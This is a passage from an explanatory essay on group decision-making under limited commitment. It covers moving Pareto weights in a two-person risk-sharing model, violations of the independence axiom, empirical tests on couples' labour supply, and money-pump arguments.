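The difference is modest, as both arrangements provide about nine tenths of the benefit of full insurance. It matters more when the members are less patient. Below a discount factor of 0.6, members cannot sustain any sharing with resetting, but with moving weights they can sustain a little down to about 0.56.

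In a model by the economists Stephen Coate and Martin Ravallion, transfers depend only on current incomes. Ligon and colleagues say its rule returns the weight ratio to its initial value whenever current incomes permit. They explain that it allows less risk-sharing because members can't exchange a claim on future consumption for help today.

Resetting is not the only alternative to moving weights, which can have harsh long-run results. In an example from Brendon and Ellison, a fifth of the population earns 1 every year. Everyone else has a 1% chance each year of earning 10 and otherwise earns 1. A government that weights everyone equally runs an insurance scheme that people can leave. At first it raises the consumption of the permanently poor to just below the average income of 1.07. Over roughly two centuries it lets their consumption fall back to 1, because it needs the money to keep its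 promises to people who were once lucky. Consumption also falls this way for those who could have been lucky but never were.

From some date on, every government, judging by equal weights, would rather abandon this plan. Brendon and Ellison therefore look for promises that current and future governments would never unanimously want to replace. Under such promises, the extra weight that a promise creates fades in the long run at the rate of the discount factor. With their factor of 0.96, half of it is gone after about 17 years. The poor keep receiving transfers forever, but the first government would consider this arrangement worse than its own best plan. Permanent increases in weight are thus optimal from the standpoint of the first date, and people living under the plan centuries later have little reason to share that standpoint.

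### A Bellman equation that includes the weights

Economists usually solve problems that extend over many dates with the Bellman equation, which reduces them to a choice between today and everything after today. If Ann and Bob could not leave, their equation would be

V(y) = max over c of { λ₁·u₁(c₁) + λ₂·u₂(c₂) + β·E[V(y′)] },

where y stands for today's incomes, y′ for tomorrow's and c for today's split. The best split would depend on y alone. But with participation constraints, y is the same at dates 3 and 5 and the best splits are (1.12, 0.88) and (0.88, 1.12), so no function of y can produce both.

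Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott identified the general problem in 1977: the equation fails when plans for the future limit what is possible today.

The equation that Marcet and Marimon put in its place includes the accumulated multipliers. For Ann and Bob it is

W(y, M) = min over μ ≥ 0, max over c, of { Σᵢ [(Mᵢ + μᵢ)·uᵢ(cᵢ) − μᵢ·Aᵢ(y)] + β·E[W(y′, M + μ)] }.

Here M stands for the weights inherited from yesterday, μ for today's multipliers and Aᵢ(y) for the value of member i's outside option. Today's split maximizes the expression, and the multipliers minimize it.

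The minimization enforces the participation constraints. A small increase in μ₁ changes the expression in proportion to what the plan is worth to Ann minus what she would get by leaving. If the plan is worth more to her than leaving, raising μ₁ would raise the expression, so the minimum is at μ₁ = 0 and her weight doesn't change. If it is worth less, raising μ₁ lowers the expression, so μ₁ rises until the gap closes. At date 2, with inherited weights of (1, 1) and μ₁ = 0, the plan would be worth −0.018 to Ann, which is 0.151 less than she would get by leaving. The gap closes when μ₁ is 0.27. The new weights, (1.27, 1), then go into tomorrow's W.

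The standard proofs for Bellman equations assume bounded quantities, but the weights can grow without limit. Marcet and Marimon adapt the proofs using the fact that doubling both weights doubles W and leaves the best split unchanged.

The older method, which tracks how much utility the composite has promised each member, also works and is better suited to finding every arrangement the members could sustain, including inefficient ones. But the correct promises at the first date are unknown until the problem has been solved, whereas the multipliers start at zero. Marcet and Marimon also use this starting point to explain time inconsistency, which they describe as the temptation to reset the accumulated multipliers to zero.

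They criticize an alternative by the economist Aldo Rustichini for a similar reason. His method makes decisions depend only on physical circumstances such as incomes and capital, so a member tempted to leave must receive all the compensation at once. The same inefficiency raises the richer member's consumption from 1.12 to 1.18 when Ann and Bob reset their weights.

### When the weights do not settle the choice

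The equation works well when each pair of weights corresponds to a single point on the frontier. But on a flat stretch, many points have the same weighted sum, as in the earlier example with linear utilities.

*Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets* (Cole and Kubler, 2011) shows that the problem can arise even when people are risk-averse. In its example, two people with logarithmic utility divide a pie at every date. The frontier is strictly curved if they can cut the pie anywhere. But if only certain cuts are possible, they may do better by choosing between cuts at random, and these mixtures form a straight line on the frontier. The recursive equation still gives the correct value for the weighted sum, but the policy derived from it can break earlier promises.

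Suppose a flat stretch of the frontier runs from (10, 2) to (4, 8), with Ann's utility first. If Ann and Bob have equal weights, every point on it scores 12. Suppose also that Bob stayed in the group earlier because he expected 5. The weights don't record the 5, so a planner who looks only at them might choose (10, 2), which would give Bob only 2.

Cole and Kubler's remedy is a lottery between the two end points, with the odds set to keep the promise. A fair coin would give Bob 2 or 8, an average of 5. The composite then must keep a record of the result of the toss as well as the weights. Bob will not leave if he loses, because the plan at either end point satisfies all later participation constraints.

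Marimon and Werner find that flat stretches can cause inconsistent plans even when nobody can leave. A planner who solves the problem again at each date may break one tie in Ann's favour and the next in Bob's, so that neither gets what they were promised in the original plan. Bloise and Siconolfi avoid ties by replacing the weights with welfare shares. Shares of 7 to 5 pick out only the point (7, 5) on the line. The shares still have to change over time, as the weights did.

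On a flat stretch, the composite therefore maximizes a sum with its current weights, but maximizing that sum does not determine what it will do.

### Weights that absorb the constraints

Suppose an outsider writes down Ann's and Bob's current weights after every possible history and then ignores the participation constraints. The same transfers solve the problem

maximize E[Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹·(M₁(h)·u₁(c₁) + M₂(h)·u₂(c₂))], subject only to the total income at each date,

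where h is the history of incomes up to date t. Consumption at one history no longer affects what is possible at another, so the composite only has to satisfy M₁·u₁′(c₁) = M₂·u₂′(c₂) each time, and the plan already does. The outsider could even call this a single utility function, defined over whole histories of incomes and consumption, and it would correctly predict every transfer for as long as the environment stayed the same.

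But this is a weak result, because suitable weights exist for any division that uses up total income and leaves both members with something. Each member's weight can be set to 1/u′(c), which with logarithmic utility is the amount they consume. So even two neighbours who share nothing are maximizing a weighted sum, with each one's weight equal to their own income.

A better test is to change the environment and see whether the same weights still describe the composite's choices. Each row of the next table changes only the outside options or the incomes, and keeps Ann and Bob's utility functions, discount factor and equal initial weights as before.

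| Environment | Favoured member's consumption | Favoured member's relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| Leaving is worth 0.02 more | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| Leaving brings a penalty of 0.05 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Leaving brings a penalty of 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| High and low incomes are 1.6 and 0.4 | 1.04 | 1.08 |

The weights from the original example give the wrong split in all the other rows. In the second row they would break up the group, because the richer member would get 0.133 by staying and 0.153 by leaving. In the last row incomes are riskier, but the weights move less because living alone is worse, so members will accept less to stay.

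The history-dependent weights are therefore not a fixed preference. They combine what the composite wants with what its members could get elsewhere, much as a price reflects both tastes and scarcity. The equal initial weights, by contrast, explain every row, provided that one also takes into account which plans are self-enforcing in each environment. (Whether Ann and Bob would actually negotiate equal weights in every environment is a separate question.)

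Whether the weights settle also depends on how patient the households are. Ligon and colleagues calculate an example in which two households with logarithmic utility each have a 10% chance of losing half their income at any date. With a discount factor below 0.855, they share no risk. Between 0.855 and 0.965, they share some of it and the weights never settle permanently. Above 0.965, the weights eventually stop moving and the households are fully insured from then on. The discount factor can partly reflect the chance that the relationship will continue, so news that one household may move away could change the weights even if nobody's tastes have changed.

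A sufficiently patient composite thus ends up maximizing a fixed weighted sum, though perhaps not the one it started with. Suppose Ann and Bob's discount factor is 0.85 instead of 0.74, and Ann's initial weight is twice Bob's. The first time Bob has a high income, he will stay only if he can expect about 0.98 at every date from then on. The ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's therefore falls from 2 to 1.04 and stays there. An observer who saw the composite only from that date on would see constant, almost equal weights and couldn't tell that Ann's had started at twice Bob's.

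## Does the composite behave like one expected-utility maximizer?

Ann and Bob's composite does not behave like one expected-utility maximizer from one menu to the next. An observer who knew nothing about their agreement would see it choose differently from the same options at different dates and rank some gambles in a way that violates the independence axiom. The observer could restore a single utility function by treating the same consumption as a different outcome after each history, but a description that flexible fits almost any behaviour. Economists have looked in data on couples for more testable signs of moving weights, and most of their tests reject both a single utility function and fixed weights.

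### One menu, three choices

Incomes were equal at dates 1, 3 and 5, so the composite had the same set of self-enforcing plans to choose from on all three dates, but it chose a different plan each time.

| Plan from an equal-income date onwards | Value to Ann | Value to Bob | Chosen at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly until incomes differ | −0.018 | −0.018 | Date 1 |
| Favour Ann until Bob has a high income | 0.133 | −0.189 | Date 3 |
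| Favour Bob until Ann has a high income | −0.189 | 0.133 | Date 5 |

Someone with one stable ranking could do this only if all three plans were equally good, but an expected-utility maximizer that respects unanimity cannot rank them equally. If favouring Ann and favouring Bob were equally good, a fair coin toss between them would be just as good as either. The toss is worth −0.028 to each member and the even plan is worth −0.018 to each, so the composite would have to rank the even plan above the toss, and therefore above the other two plans. Yet at dates 3 and 5 it chooses one of the other two instead.

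An observer could predict all these choices from which member was rich most recently, but without a record of past incomes, the composite's tastes would seem to change for no reason. The change shows up only when the observer compares choices made at different dates, because the composite initially ranks plans by an equally weighted sum of the members' utilities, and that ranking satisfies all four axioms.

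### Gambles over what the group will face

The composite may also have to choose between prospects that come from outside, such as which crops to plant. In these choices it can violate the independence axiom even before the members have any history.

Suppose Ann and Bob must choose one of three crops and grow it forever. The steady crop gives each of them an income of 1 at every date. The patchy crop gives one of them 1.5 and the other 0.5, and each is equally likely to get the larger income. At each date, the mixed crop behaves like the steady crop with probability 1/3 and like the patchy crop with probability 2/3, which is the income pattern Ann and Bob have had so far.

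With the steady crop, each member consumes 1 forever. The same is true with the patchy crop, because the member with the high income would get −0.004 by leaving, slightly less than the 0 from a permanent even split. The composite is therefore indifferent between these two crops. With the mixed crop, a third of all dates bring equal incomes, which makes living alone less risky and raises the value of leaving to 0.133 for the member with the high income. That is more than the even split offers, so the split can't last, and each member's average utility falls to −0.007 per date. The composite therefore prefers either pure crop to a mixture of the two.

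If the composite gave each pair of incomes a score and ranked crops by their average scores, then whenever the steady and patchy crops tied, the mixed crop would have to tie with them. But the mixed crop is worse, because it leaves fewer plans that both Ann and Bob will keep. Their total income is 2 whichever crop they grow, and their tastes and initial weights stay the same.

This gamble recurs at every date, and a utility function over whole streams of income need not be linear in the probabilities for a single date. But a one-off gamble can violate the axiom too. Suppose Ann can give up as much as 1 unit of utility today to help Bob, who gains four times what she gives up. Tomorrow the group will receive either a gift worth 2 to Ann and nothing to Bob, or one worth 2 to Bob and nothing to Ann. They can't share or sell the gifts, and a member who has left gets nothing.

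If Ann's gift comes with probability p, its expected value to her is 2p, so she would rather leave than bear a cost above 2p. With equal weights, the composite's score is 2 for the gift plus 3 for each unit of cost Ann bears.

| Chance of Ann's gift | Cost Ann is willing to bear | Composite's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

The composite ranks Ann's gift above Bob's. By the independence axiom, it should then rank Ann's gift for certain above a 50% chance of each. Instead it is indifferent, because a 50% chance of her gift is enough for Ann to help in full. If promises were binding, Ann could agree to help in full whatever the odds, and the score would be 5 in every row.

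The composite also does better when it doesn't know which gift is coming. If Ann found out before helping, an even chance of each gift would be worth only 3.5 on average, because she would refuse to help whenever the gift was Bob's.

### Induced preferences

A person acting alone can break the independence axiom for a related reason, without being irrational. Suppose a farmer can sow either rice, which is worth 10 to her in a wet year and nothing otherwise, or millet, which is worth 10 in a dry year and nothing otherwise. If she knows the year will be wet, it is worth 10 to her, and the same is true if she knows it will be dry. But an even chance of each is worth only 5, because she has to sow before she knows which it will be.

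The farmer maximizes expected utility over harvests, yet her ranking of weather gambles is not linear in the probabilities. Economists call this ranking an induced preference because it comes from a decision that the description of the gamble leaves out. Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and induced preferences*, relate such rankings to preferences that depend on when uncertainty resolves. Machina (1984), in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, studies the shape of induced preferences, using tools he had developed for people who don't maximize expected utility.

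If we plot the value of each of the farmer's options against the chance of rain, each option gives a straight line, and her induced preference follows the highest line at each point. The resulting curve never rises above a straight line drawn between its ends. A gamble is therefore never worth more to her than the weighted average of its outcomes, and learning the outcome early never hurts her.

For the composite, the probabilities also determine which options exist. If a one-off gamble yields x with probability p and y otherwise, its value is

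V(p) = max over plans c in S(p) of { p·W(c, x) + (1 − p)·W(c, y) },

where W is the weighted sum of utilities that a plan gives in each case, and S(p) is the set of self-enforcing plans. If S(p) were the same for every p, the composite would be in the farmer's position. Because it varies, the curve can bend either way. The composite's value sags between the two pure crops and bulges between the two gifts.

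An observer who watched the farmer sow could soon work out that she was maximizing expected utility. Watching Ann and Bob's transfers would not be enough, because the observer would also have to know what each of them could get by leaving, even if neither ever left.

### Machina's parent

The usual argument against letting history influence choices relies on a principle that decision theorists call consequentialism, in a narrower sense than the one in ethics. A chooser who follows it decides at each point as though she had just arrived there, ignoring any risks she has already run. The economist Peter Hammond observed that if she is also dynamically consistent, she must maximize expected utility. A consequentialist who breaks the independence axiom will therefore abandon some of her plans, and traders could exploit her for doing so.

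Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism. His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. This preference violates the independence axiom, under which a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as each.

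A mother tosses a coin to decide whether Abigail or Benjamin gets a treat, and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, so by her own standards she should toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance.

Her refusal makes sense if she judges the whole procedure. Handing over the treat completes a procedure in which each child had a 50% chance of getting it. If her rule were to toss again whenever Abigail won the first toss, Abigail's chance would have been 25%. More generally, suppose a fair coin has come up heads, and tails would have led to lottery r. Machina's chooser then decides between p and q by comparing ½p + ½r with ½q + ½r. She made the same comparison before the toss, so she has no reason to change her plan.

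Bob's complaint at date 3 resembles Benjamin's. He wants a new even split, and the composite refuses because of something that has already happened. But the mother refuses because Benjamin would have won if the coin had landed the other way. If he had never had a chance of winning, she would have good reason to toss again. Ann and Bob's composite refuses because Ann actually gave up 0.38 at date 2 in return for better treatment later.

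The composite also doesn't need the mother's unusual attitude to risk. It can start with an equally weighted sum of expected utilities and still have good reason to treat equal incomes differently at dates 3 and 5. So its behaviour is not evidence that the independence axiom is wrong for individuals. (Scott Garrabrant, by contrast, rejects the axiom itself in his theory of geometric rationality, partly out of concern for fairness between members.)

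In practice, Machina's defence may require the chooser to remember a great deal. If Benjamin also lost last week's toss, or only narrowly missed some other treat, it isn't obvious where the procedure began. Ann and Bob's composite has to remember only the ratio of their current weights.

### History as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome responds differently to cases like the mother's. He argues that she hasn't broken the independence axiom, because "Abigail gets the treat" is not a complete description of an outcome. Getting it after a fair toss differs from getting it through favouritism. If a fair award is worth 1 to the mother and an unfair one 0.8, then a coin toss is worth 1 and giving the treat to either child outright is worth 0.8. If Abigail wins the toss, a second toss might give Benjamin the treat unfairly, so it is worth less than letting her keep it. With these utilities,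 all the mother's choices maximize expected utility.

We can treat Ann and Bob in the same way. Consuming 1.12 when Bob owes you a favour then counts as a different outcome from consuming 1.12 when he doesn't. The options at dates 3 and 5 come with different histories, so the composite never faces the same menu twice and its choices cannot contradict each other.

The weakness of this approach is that it can fit any behavior if every history creates new outcomes. An observer can give a utility of 1 to whatever the composite does and 0 to everything it could have done instead. This would fit Ann and Bob, but also two people who divided their income by rolling dice. To avoid this, Broome allows two outcomes to count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. A kept promise and a broken one probably pass this test. But the observer then has to decide what it is rational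 to care about, and can't do that from the composite's choices alone.

Redescribing outcomes also makes the axioms harder to apply. They require a ranking of all lotteries over outcomes, including one that is certain to produce "Abigail wins a fair toss", but a toss she is certain to win isn't fair. Likewise, the composite would have to compare options in which Ann is rewarded for a past sacrifice she certainly never made.

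Harsanyi's theorem poses a further problem. Ann and Bob care only about what they consume, so if the composite's utility were a fixed weighted sum of theirs, two outcomes with the same consumption would be equally good for the composite, whatever their histories. Including the histories in the description of outcomes would then make no difference, and the composite's choices would again look inconsistent.

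The utility function with history-dependent weights, M₁(h)·u₁(c₁) + M₂(h)·u₂(c₂), predicts the composite's choices but violates unanimity. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal incomes at dates 1 and 3, and one of them is rich at date 2, with equal probability. The weights at date 3 are (1.27, 1) if Ann was rich at date 2 and (1, 1.27) if Bob was.

Suppose Ann's utility at date 3 rises by 0.01 if she was rich and falls by 0.01 if Bob was. Before date 1, Ann is indifferent to this change, and it doesn't affect Bob. But it raises the value of the function with moving weights, which multiplies Ann's gain by 1.27 and her loss by 1. Shared indifference therefore fails, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply. His sum might apply again if Ann and Bob themselves cared about keeping promises, but it would then add up different utility functions from the ones they started with.

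Another way to explain inconsistent choices is to leave the outcomes alone and assume that the chooser has more than one member. In *Consume now or later?*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) ask whether households that seem to change their minds about spending over time could consist of people with stable preferences. When they allow the members of a household to differ somewhat in patience, they can account for the choices of 98.4% of their sample. This shows that inconsistency in a group needn't come from inconsistent members. However, the data cover each household only briefly, so the theory has few chances to fail.

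### What a test on couples can tell apart

Couples are a natural place to look for moving weights, because both partners have their own preferences and often their own incomes, and no contract can bind them to stay together. Economists describe couples in four ways, which lead to different predictions about wages. Suppose one partner gets an unexpected pay rise, and consider only its effect on the weights, not the extra money it brings the household.

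| Description of the couple | Effect of a pay surprise now | Effect of a past pay surprise |
|---|---|---|
| One utility function | None | None |
| Fixed weights (full commitment) | None | None |
| New bargain in every period (no commitment) | Shifts the weights | None |
| Moving weights (limited commitment) | Shifts the weights if a constraint binds | Lasts until another constraint binds |

Early tests used data on spending rather than pay. If a person maximizes one utility function and we compensate her for price changes, the effect of the price of bread on how much fuel she buys equals the effect of the price of fuel on how much bread she buys. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested this symmetry on Canadian surveys of household spending. They rejected it for two-person households but not for people living alone. They also rejected income pooling,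 the idea that a couple's spending depends only on their total income and not on who receives it.

A couple with fixed weights would pass the symmetry test, because a fixed weighted sum behaves like one utility function. If the weights depend on prices or incomes, the couple would fail the test, but price changes could disturb the symmetry only through the one relative weight that two people have. Browning and Chiappori tested this restriction and others implied by efficient bargaining, and could not reject any of them.

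So couples in these surveys do not behave like one person, and their spending fits a weighted sum whose weights depend on circumstances. But the test gives little evidence about when those weights were set. Couples may have agreed on different weights when they married, depending on what each partner expected to earn, and never changed them.

Testing whether weights are fixed at marriage requires observing a couple's behaviour over time. Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, used the US Consumer Expenditure Survey to study how spending changes from one period to the next. Under full commitment, new information about the partners' bargaining positions should not change how they share. Mazzocco strongly rejected full commitment, and therefore also a single utility function, which is a special case of his full-commitment model. His results cannot be used to determine whether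 couples strike a new bargain in every period or keep the old weights until someone is tempted to leave.

In *Household Sharing and Commitment*, Lise and Yamada (2019) analysed Japanese panel data on each spouse's consumption and the time each spent on leisure, paid work and housework. The wages that husbands and wives could expect when they married strongly affected how they shared later. In an earlier version, Lise and Yamada (2014) reported that unexpected changes in relative wages also shifted the wife's Pareto weight, by about half as much as differences between couples would suggest, but only large changes had a statistically significant effect.

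This fits the interval rule, under which small shocks often change nothing. A couple that renegotiated every period would respond to small shocks too, but those responses would be small and hard to distinguish from noise. The pattern therefore favours moving weights without ruling out constant bargaining.

### Looking for memory

The effects of past shocks provide a sharper test. *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply* (Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues, 2023) uses US survey data, collected every two years from 1999 to 2019, on married couples in which both spouses worked. Its main estimates use 8,513 observations.

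They first separated unexpected wage changes from those predictable from age, education and similar characteristics, then examined how the unexpected changes affected working hours. A spouse whose Pareto weight rises should get more leisure and so work less, while the other spouse works more. The researchers controlled for household income, wealth, spending and the partner's earnings so that they wouldn't mistake a richer couple for one whose weights had changed. They did not use the effect of a person's own current wage in the basic test, because a higher wage also makes each hour of work more rewarding.

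Past surprises did matter. Husbands and wives who had received good wage news in the previous survey period subsequently worked less. Husbands also worked more after their wives had received good news. The corresponding effect on wives had the expected sign, but the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. They rejected both full commitment and no commitment at the 0.1% level. In a second analysis, which modelled how the effects depend on hours and earnings, the evidence against no commitment was weaker, with p-values between 0.025 and 0.052. (A p-value is the probability of getting results at least this far from a hypothesis if it is true.)

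Theloudis and colleagues also found that changes in a spouse's weight fade surprisingly quickly. They estimate that a 1% change in one period goes with a change of only about 0.015% in the next. In Ann and Bob's plan, by contrast, a change in the weight ratio carries over completely unless a constraint binds. Perhaps most couples face a new temptation to leave within two years, and its effect on the weights replaces that of the old one. Many couples may also come close to bargaining anew each period. Couples differed greatly, though, and the behaviour of many fits full commitment.

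Their test cannot distinguish fixed weights from a single utility function, because it detects only changes in the weights, and both imply that the weights don't change. Telling them apart requires comparing couples with different starting points or using evidence like Browning and Chiappori's.

The US study also could not formally reject limited commitment. If a wife's good wage news reduced her leisure in later years, that effect of past news would count against both full commitment and no commitment. Limited commitment would be the only model left, even though it predicts more leisure. Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026) therefore also test the direction of each effect in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*. Their data cover 39,804 married or cohabiting couples in 15 European countries between 2005 and 2019. The table gives p-values for five of the countries.

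| Country | Full commitment | No commitment | Limited commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.686 |
| Italy | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.284 |
| Hungary | 0.061 | 0.066 | 0.989 |
| Greece | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.087 |
| United Kingdom | 0.498 | 0.381 | 0.486 |

Chiappori and colleagues reject the full-commitment model at the 5% level in nine countries, and at the 10% level in Hungary and Spain. In the same 11 countries, they reject the no-commitment model at least at the 10% level. They cannot reject the limited-commitment model at the 5% level in any country, although they come close in Greece.

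Failure to reject a description is good evidence for it only where the data could have rejected it. The United Kingdom data reject none of the descriptions, so we can't use them to determine which is right. The Austrian evidence is more persuasive because past wage surprises have some clear effects there, all in the predicted direction. In France, limited commitment passes the overall test even though one significant estimate has the wrong sign.

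The researchers also added wage surprises from one year further back, which made the test stricter but left only 26,032 of the original 65,716 observations. Limited commitment was still the only one of the three descriptions they could not reject in seven countries, but in Cyprus they rejected all three.

Where the weights move, behaviour usually changes only modestly. In most of the countries where the estimates fit limited commitment, a 10% change in last year's wage changes this year's hours by at most 1% through its effect on bargaining. In Italy and Luxembourg, the effect can be about three times as large. So over a year or two, a couple may look much like one decision-maker even if its weights are moving.

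The US and European samples exclude couples who separated before researchers had observed them for three consecutive periods. Some of these couples may have separated because no change in the weights could have kept both partners in the relationship.

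## Can a composite with moving weights be money-pumped?

A trader can exploit a composite that treats its current weights as its preferences. Each time the weights move, the composite will pay to exchange what it holds, and later it will pay again to change back. A composite that follows its members' original agreement avoids these losses if the members foresaw the trades and could have kept to a plan that excluded them. It can still lose to a trader who deals with its members one at a time. The members would also pay anyone who could make their promises binding.

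### What a money pump has to show

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a story set in 1955. A dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better, so she pays him $20 to switch. She then pays $20 to become an associate professor at $5,500, because the title is better and the pay only slightly worse. For the same reason, she pays another $20 to return to the full professorship. She now has her first offer back and is $60 poorer.

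Her loss shows that her preferences are irrational only if she could have foreseen it, since a rational person can also lose money to a trader who knows more than she does. On Gustafsson's definition, a money-pump argument must show that someone would pay for what she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what offers she would face.

The dean's scheme fails this test. A candidate who knows all the offers can predict that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would only lead back to the full professorship. She therefore stops at the assistant professorship, which she prefers to the original offer even after paying $20. She is using backward induction, which means reasoning from the last choice to the first.

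But the dean can money-pump her by changing the order. He first asks for $20 to leave her alone. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship, and if she turns that down, the assistant professorship. She knows she would accept the last offer, and she prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one, so she would take the associate professorship when he offered it. If she refuses to pay, then, she will end up an associate professor, and she would rather pay $20 and stay a full professor. So she pays, although she could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing every offer.

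Gustafsson uses a similar scheme against people who violate the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers a pear to a plum, but prefers an even chance of a plum or a fig to an even chance of a pear or a fig. She holds the plum-or-fig gamble, and a trader tells her that if she wins the plum, he will offer her a pear for it. She knows she would accept, which would turn her gamble into the one she likes less. So she pays the trader not to make the offer, when she could have kept her gamble for free by declining the pear.

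Ann and Bob's composite violates the same axiom in the gift example. It ranks Ann's gift above Bob's, but it scores an even chance of each as highly as Ann's gift for certain. Gustafsson doesn't discuss composites, but we can try his scheme on this one by letting a trader offer to replace Bob's gift with Ann's. If Ann has already helped Bob, her willingness to help no longer depends on the gift, so either gift adds 2 to the score and the composite declines. If she hasn't, the exchange raises the score from 2 to 5 because she will now help in full, so the composite pays and gains from the trade. It has no reason in either case to pay the trader to stay away.

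### A ticket that keeps changing hands

The moving weights look easier to exploit. The following example extends Ann and Bob's income-sharing plan and doesn't come from the literature.

At date 1, Ann and Bob own a ticket that will give Bob 0.011 units of utility on a later payment date. Up to and including that date, a trader will exchange it for a ticket that gives Ann 0.010 units on the same date, or exchange it back. Each member owes a fee of 0.0005 units per exchange, due on the payment date, so discounting makes no difference. All these amounts are too small to affect the weights noticeably.

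Suppose the composite values the tickets by today's weights. The table sets Bob's weight to 1.

| | Ann's ticket | Bob's ticket | Gain from holding the better ticket | Cost of an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is favoured (ratio 1.27) | 0.0127 | 0.0110 | 0.0017 | 0.0011 |
| Bob is favoured (ratio 0.79) | 0.0079 | 0.0110 | 0.0031 | 0.0009 |

The composite will pay for an exchange whenever the favoured member changes. In the five dates described earlier, Ann became rich at date 2 and Bob at date 4, so the composite switches to Ann's ticket at date 2 and back to Bob's at date 4. If the ticket pays at date 5, Bob receives 0.011, the same as without any exchanges, but each member owes 0.001 in fees, so both are certain to be worse off. The favoured member changes at about one date in three, so over thirty dates each member would pay about 0.005, nearly half of what the ticket is worth.

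The composite mistakenly applies today's weights to a payment that arrives later. It should use the weights that will apply when the payment arrives. Today's weights rank whole plans from today onwards only when combined with the participation constraints. A payment to Bob at a date when he is favoured also helps keep him in the group, and today's weights alone leave out that benefit.

Suppose Ann is favoured, with weights of 1.27 for her and 1 for Bob, and the ticket pays at the next date. With probability 2/3 the weights will not change, and with probability 1/3 Bob will have the high income and his weight will rise to 1.62. His expected weight is therefore 1.21, and the expected weights have a ratio of only 1.05. The same calculation for other dates gives:

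| When the ticket pays | Weight ratio (Ann/Bob) if Ann is favoured today | Weight ratio (Ann/Bob) if Bob is favoured today |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| At the next date | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Two dates from now | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Ann's ticket is better only if the ratio is above 1.1. So a composite that follows its contract keeps Bob's ticket until the payment date, whoever is favoured in the meantime. If Ann is favoured on that date, it exchanges the ticket once, so it never pays more than one fee.

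### Four ways of dealing with the future

Gustafsson distinguishes several kinds of chooser. A myopic chooser judges each offer as if it were the last, and a naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. A chooser who uses backward induction predicts her own later choices and takes them into account. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and sticks to it.

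A composite that mistakes its current weights for tastes loses money if it is myopic. It also loses money if it is naive, provided the trader gives it a reason to hurry by charging slightly more for late exchanges. *Consume now or later?* considers the possibility that couples keep renegotiating, and such couples could be vulnerable in this way.

Backward induction stops the repeated exchanges but allows another loss. Suppose that at date 1, when the weights are equal, the trader offers to seal Bob's ticket so that nobody can exchange it. The sealed ticket is worth 0.011. If the ticket is left unsealed, the composite can predict that it will switch to Ann's ticket if she is favoured on the payment date, which happens about half the time. By equal weights, that outcome is worth 0.009, which is 0.010 minus 0.001 in fees. The unsealed ticket is therefore worth 0.010 on average, and the composite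 would pay almost 0.001 to have it sealed. Like the candidate who pays the dean to leave her alone, the composite pays for something it could have had for free by declining every exchange.

A composite that follows its contract refuses to pay for the seal. It already counts the later exchange as an improvement, because giving Ann a little extra when she is favoured helps keep her in the group.

The ticket trades are not a money pump in Gustafsson's sense, which requires the chooser's preferences to stay fixed throughout. Someone whose tastes change can lose money even if nothing was wrong with her preferences at any one time. The example shows only that a composite should not treat its current weights as tastes.

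Following a contract might seem to require resolute choice, which Gustafsson rejects. He argues that if a resolute chooser still prefers to abandon her plan, it is irrational for her to carry it out. If adopting the plan changed her preferences, she escaped exploitation only by giving up the preferences that exposed her to it. Merely having made a plan gives her no reason to care about it now.

These objections are weaker against a composite. When Bob hands over 0.12 at date 3, he still prefers staying to leaving, and Ann would refuse to cancel the plan. So the composite can keep to its plan even though neither member values plan-keeping for its own sake. Gustafsson's second point still has some force, since the composite avoids the loss only because it stops ranking plans by equal weights alone after date 1.

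### Why foreseen trades cannot hurt everyone

The composite would avoid being money-pumped even if the numbers in the ticket example were different. The general argument follows directly from the definition of a constrained-efficient plan, though it is not taken from any of the works cited here.

Suppose the members know which trades they will be offered, or at least how likely each offer is, and their plan includes trades that are certain to leave every member worse off than declining them would. If a plan that declines those trades satisfies every participation constraint, it is better for everyone, so the original plan was not constrained-efficient.

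In a simple money pump, the second plan usually satisfies the constraints. If the trades only return the composite to what it already held, minus the fees, declining them leaves each member with at least as much at every date. Members who were willing to stay and pay the fees will also stay without the fees, as long as leaving has not become more attractive.

The exception is a payment that makes leaving less attractive. Suppose Ann and Bob pay the village council to punish anyone who leaves. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.05 cut the favoured member's consumption from 1.12 to 1.07, which improved the insurance for both. Without the payments, that plan would collapse. An observer might still think Ann and Bob are paying for nothing, because nobody ever leaves and the council never has to act.

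The argument also covers only losses that every member suffers. An efficient plan may well include trades that cost Ann something and benefit Bob.

Suppose instead that every offer to exchange tickets is a surprise, and the members always believe it is their last chance. A composite that uses the right weights for future payments will still keep Bob's ticket until the payment date. If both tickets paid 0.010, it might exchange them more than once, but the trader could charge very little until the last date or two, because the ratio is within about 1% of 1 two dates ahead.

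An ordinary expected-utility maximizer can lose money in the same way. Someone with a bet on an election may pay to switch sides when the polls turn, pay again to switch back when they reverse, and end up with her original bet and less money. If she couldn't foresee the later offers, her losses don't show that her preferences were inconsistent.

### Dealing with the members one at a time

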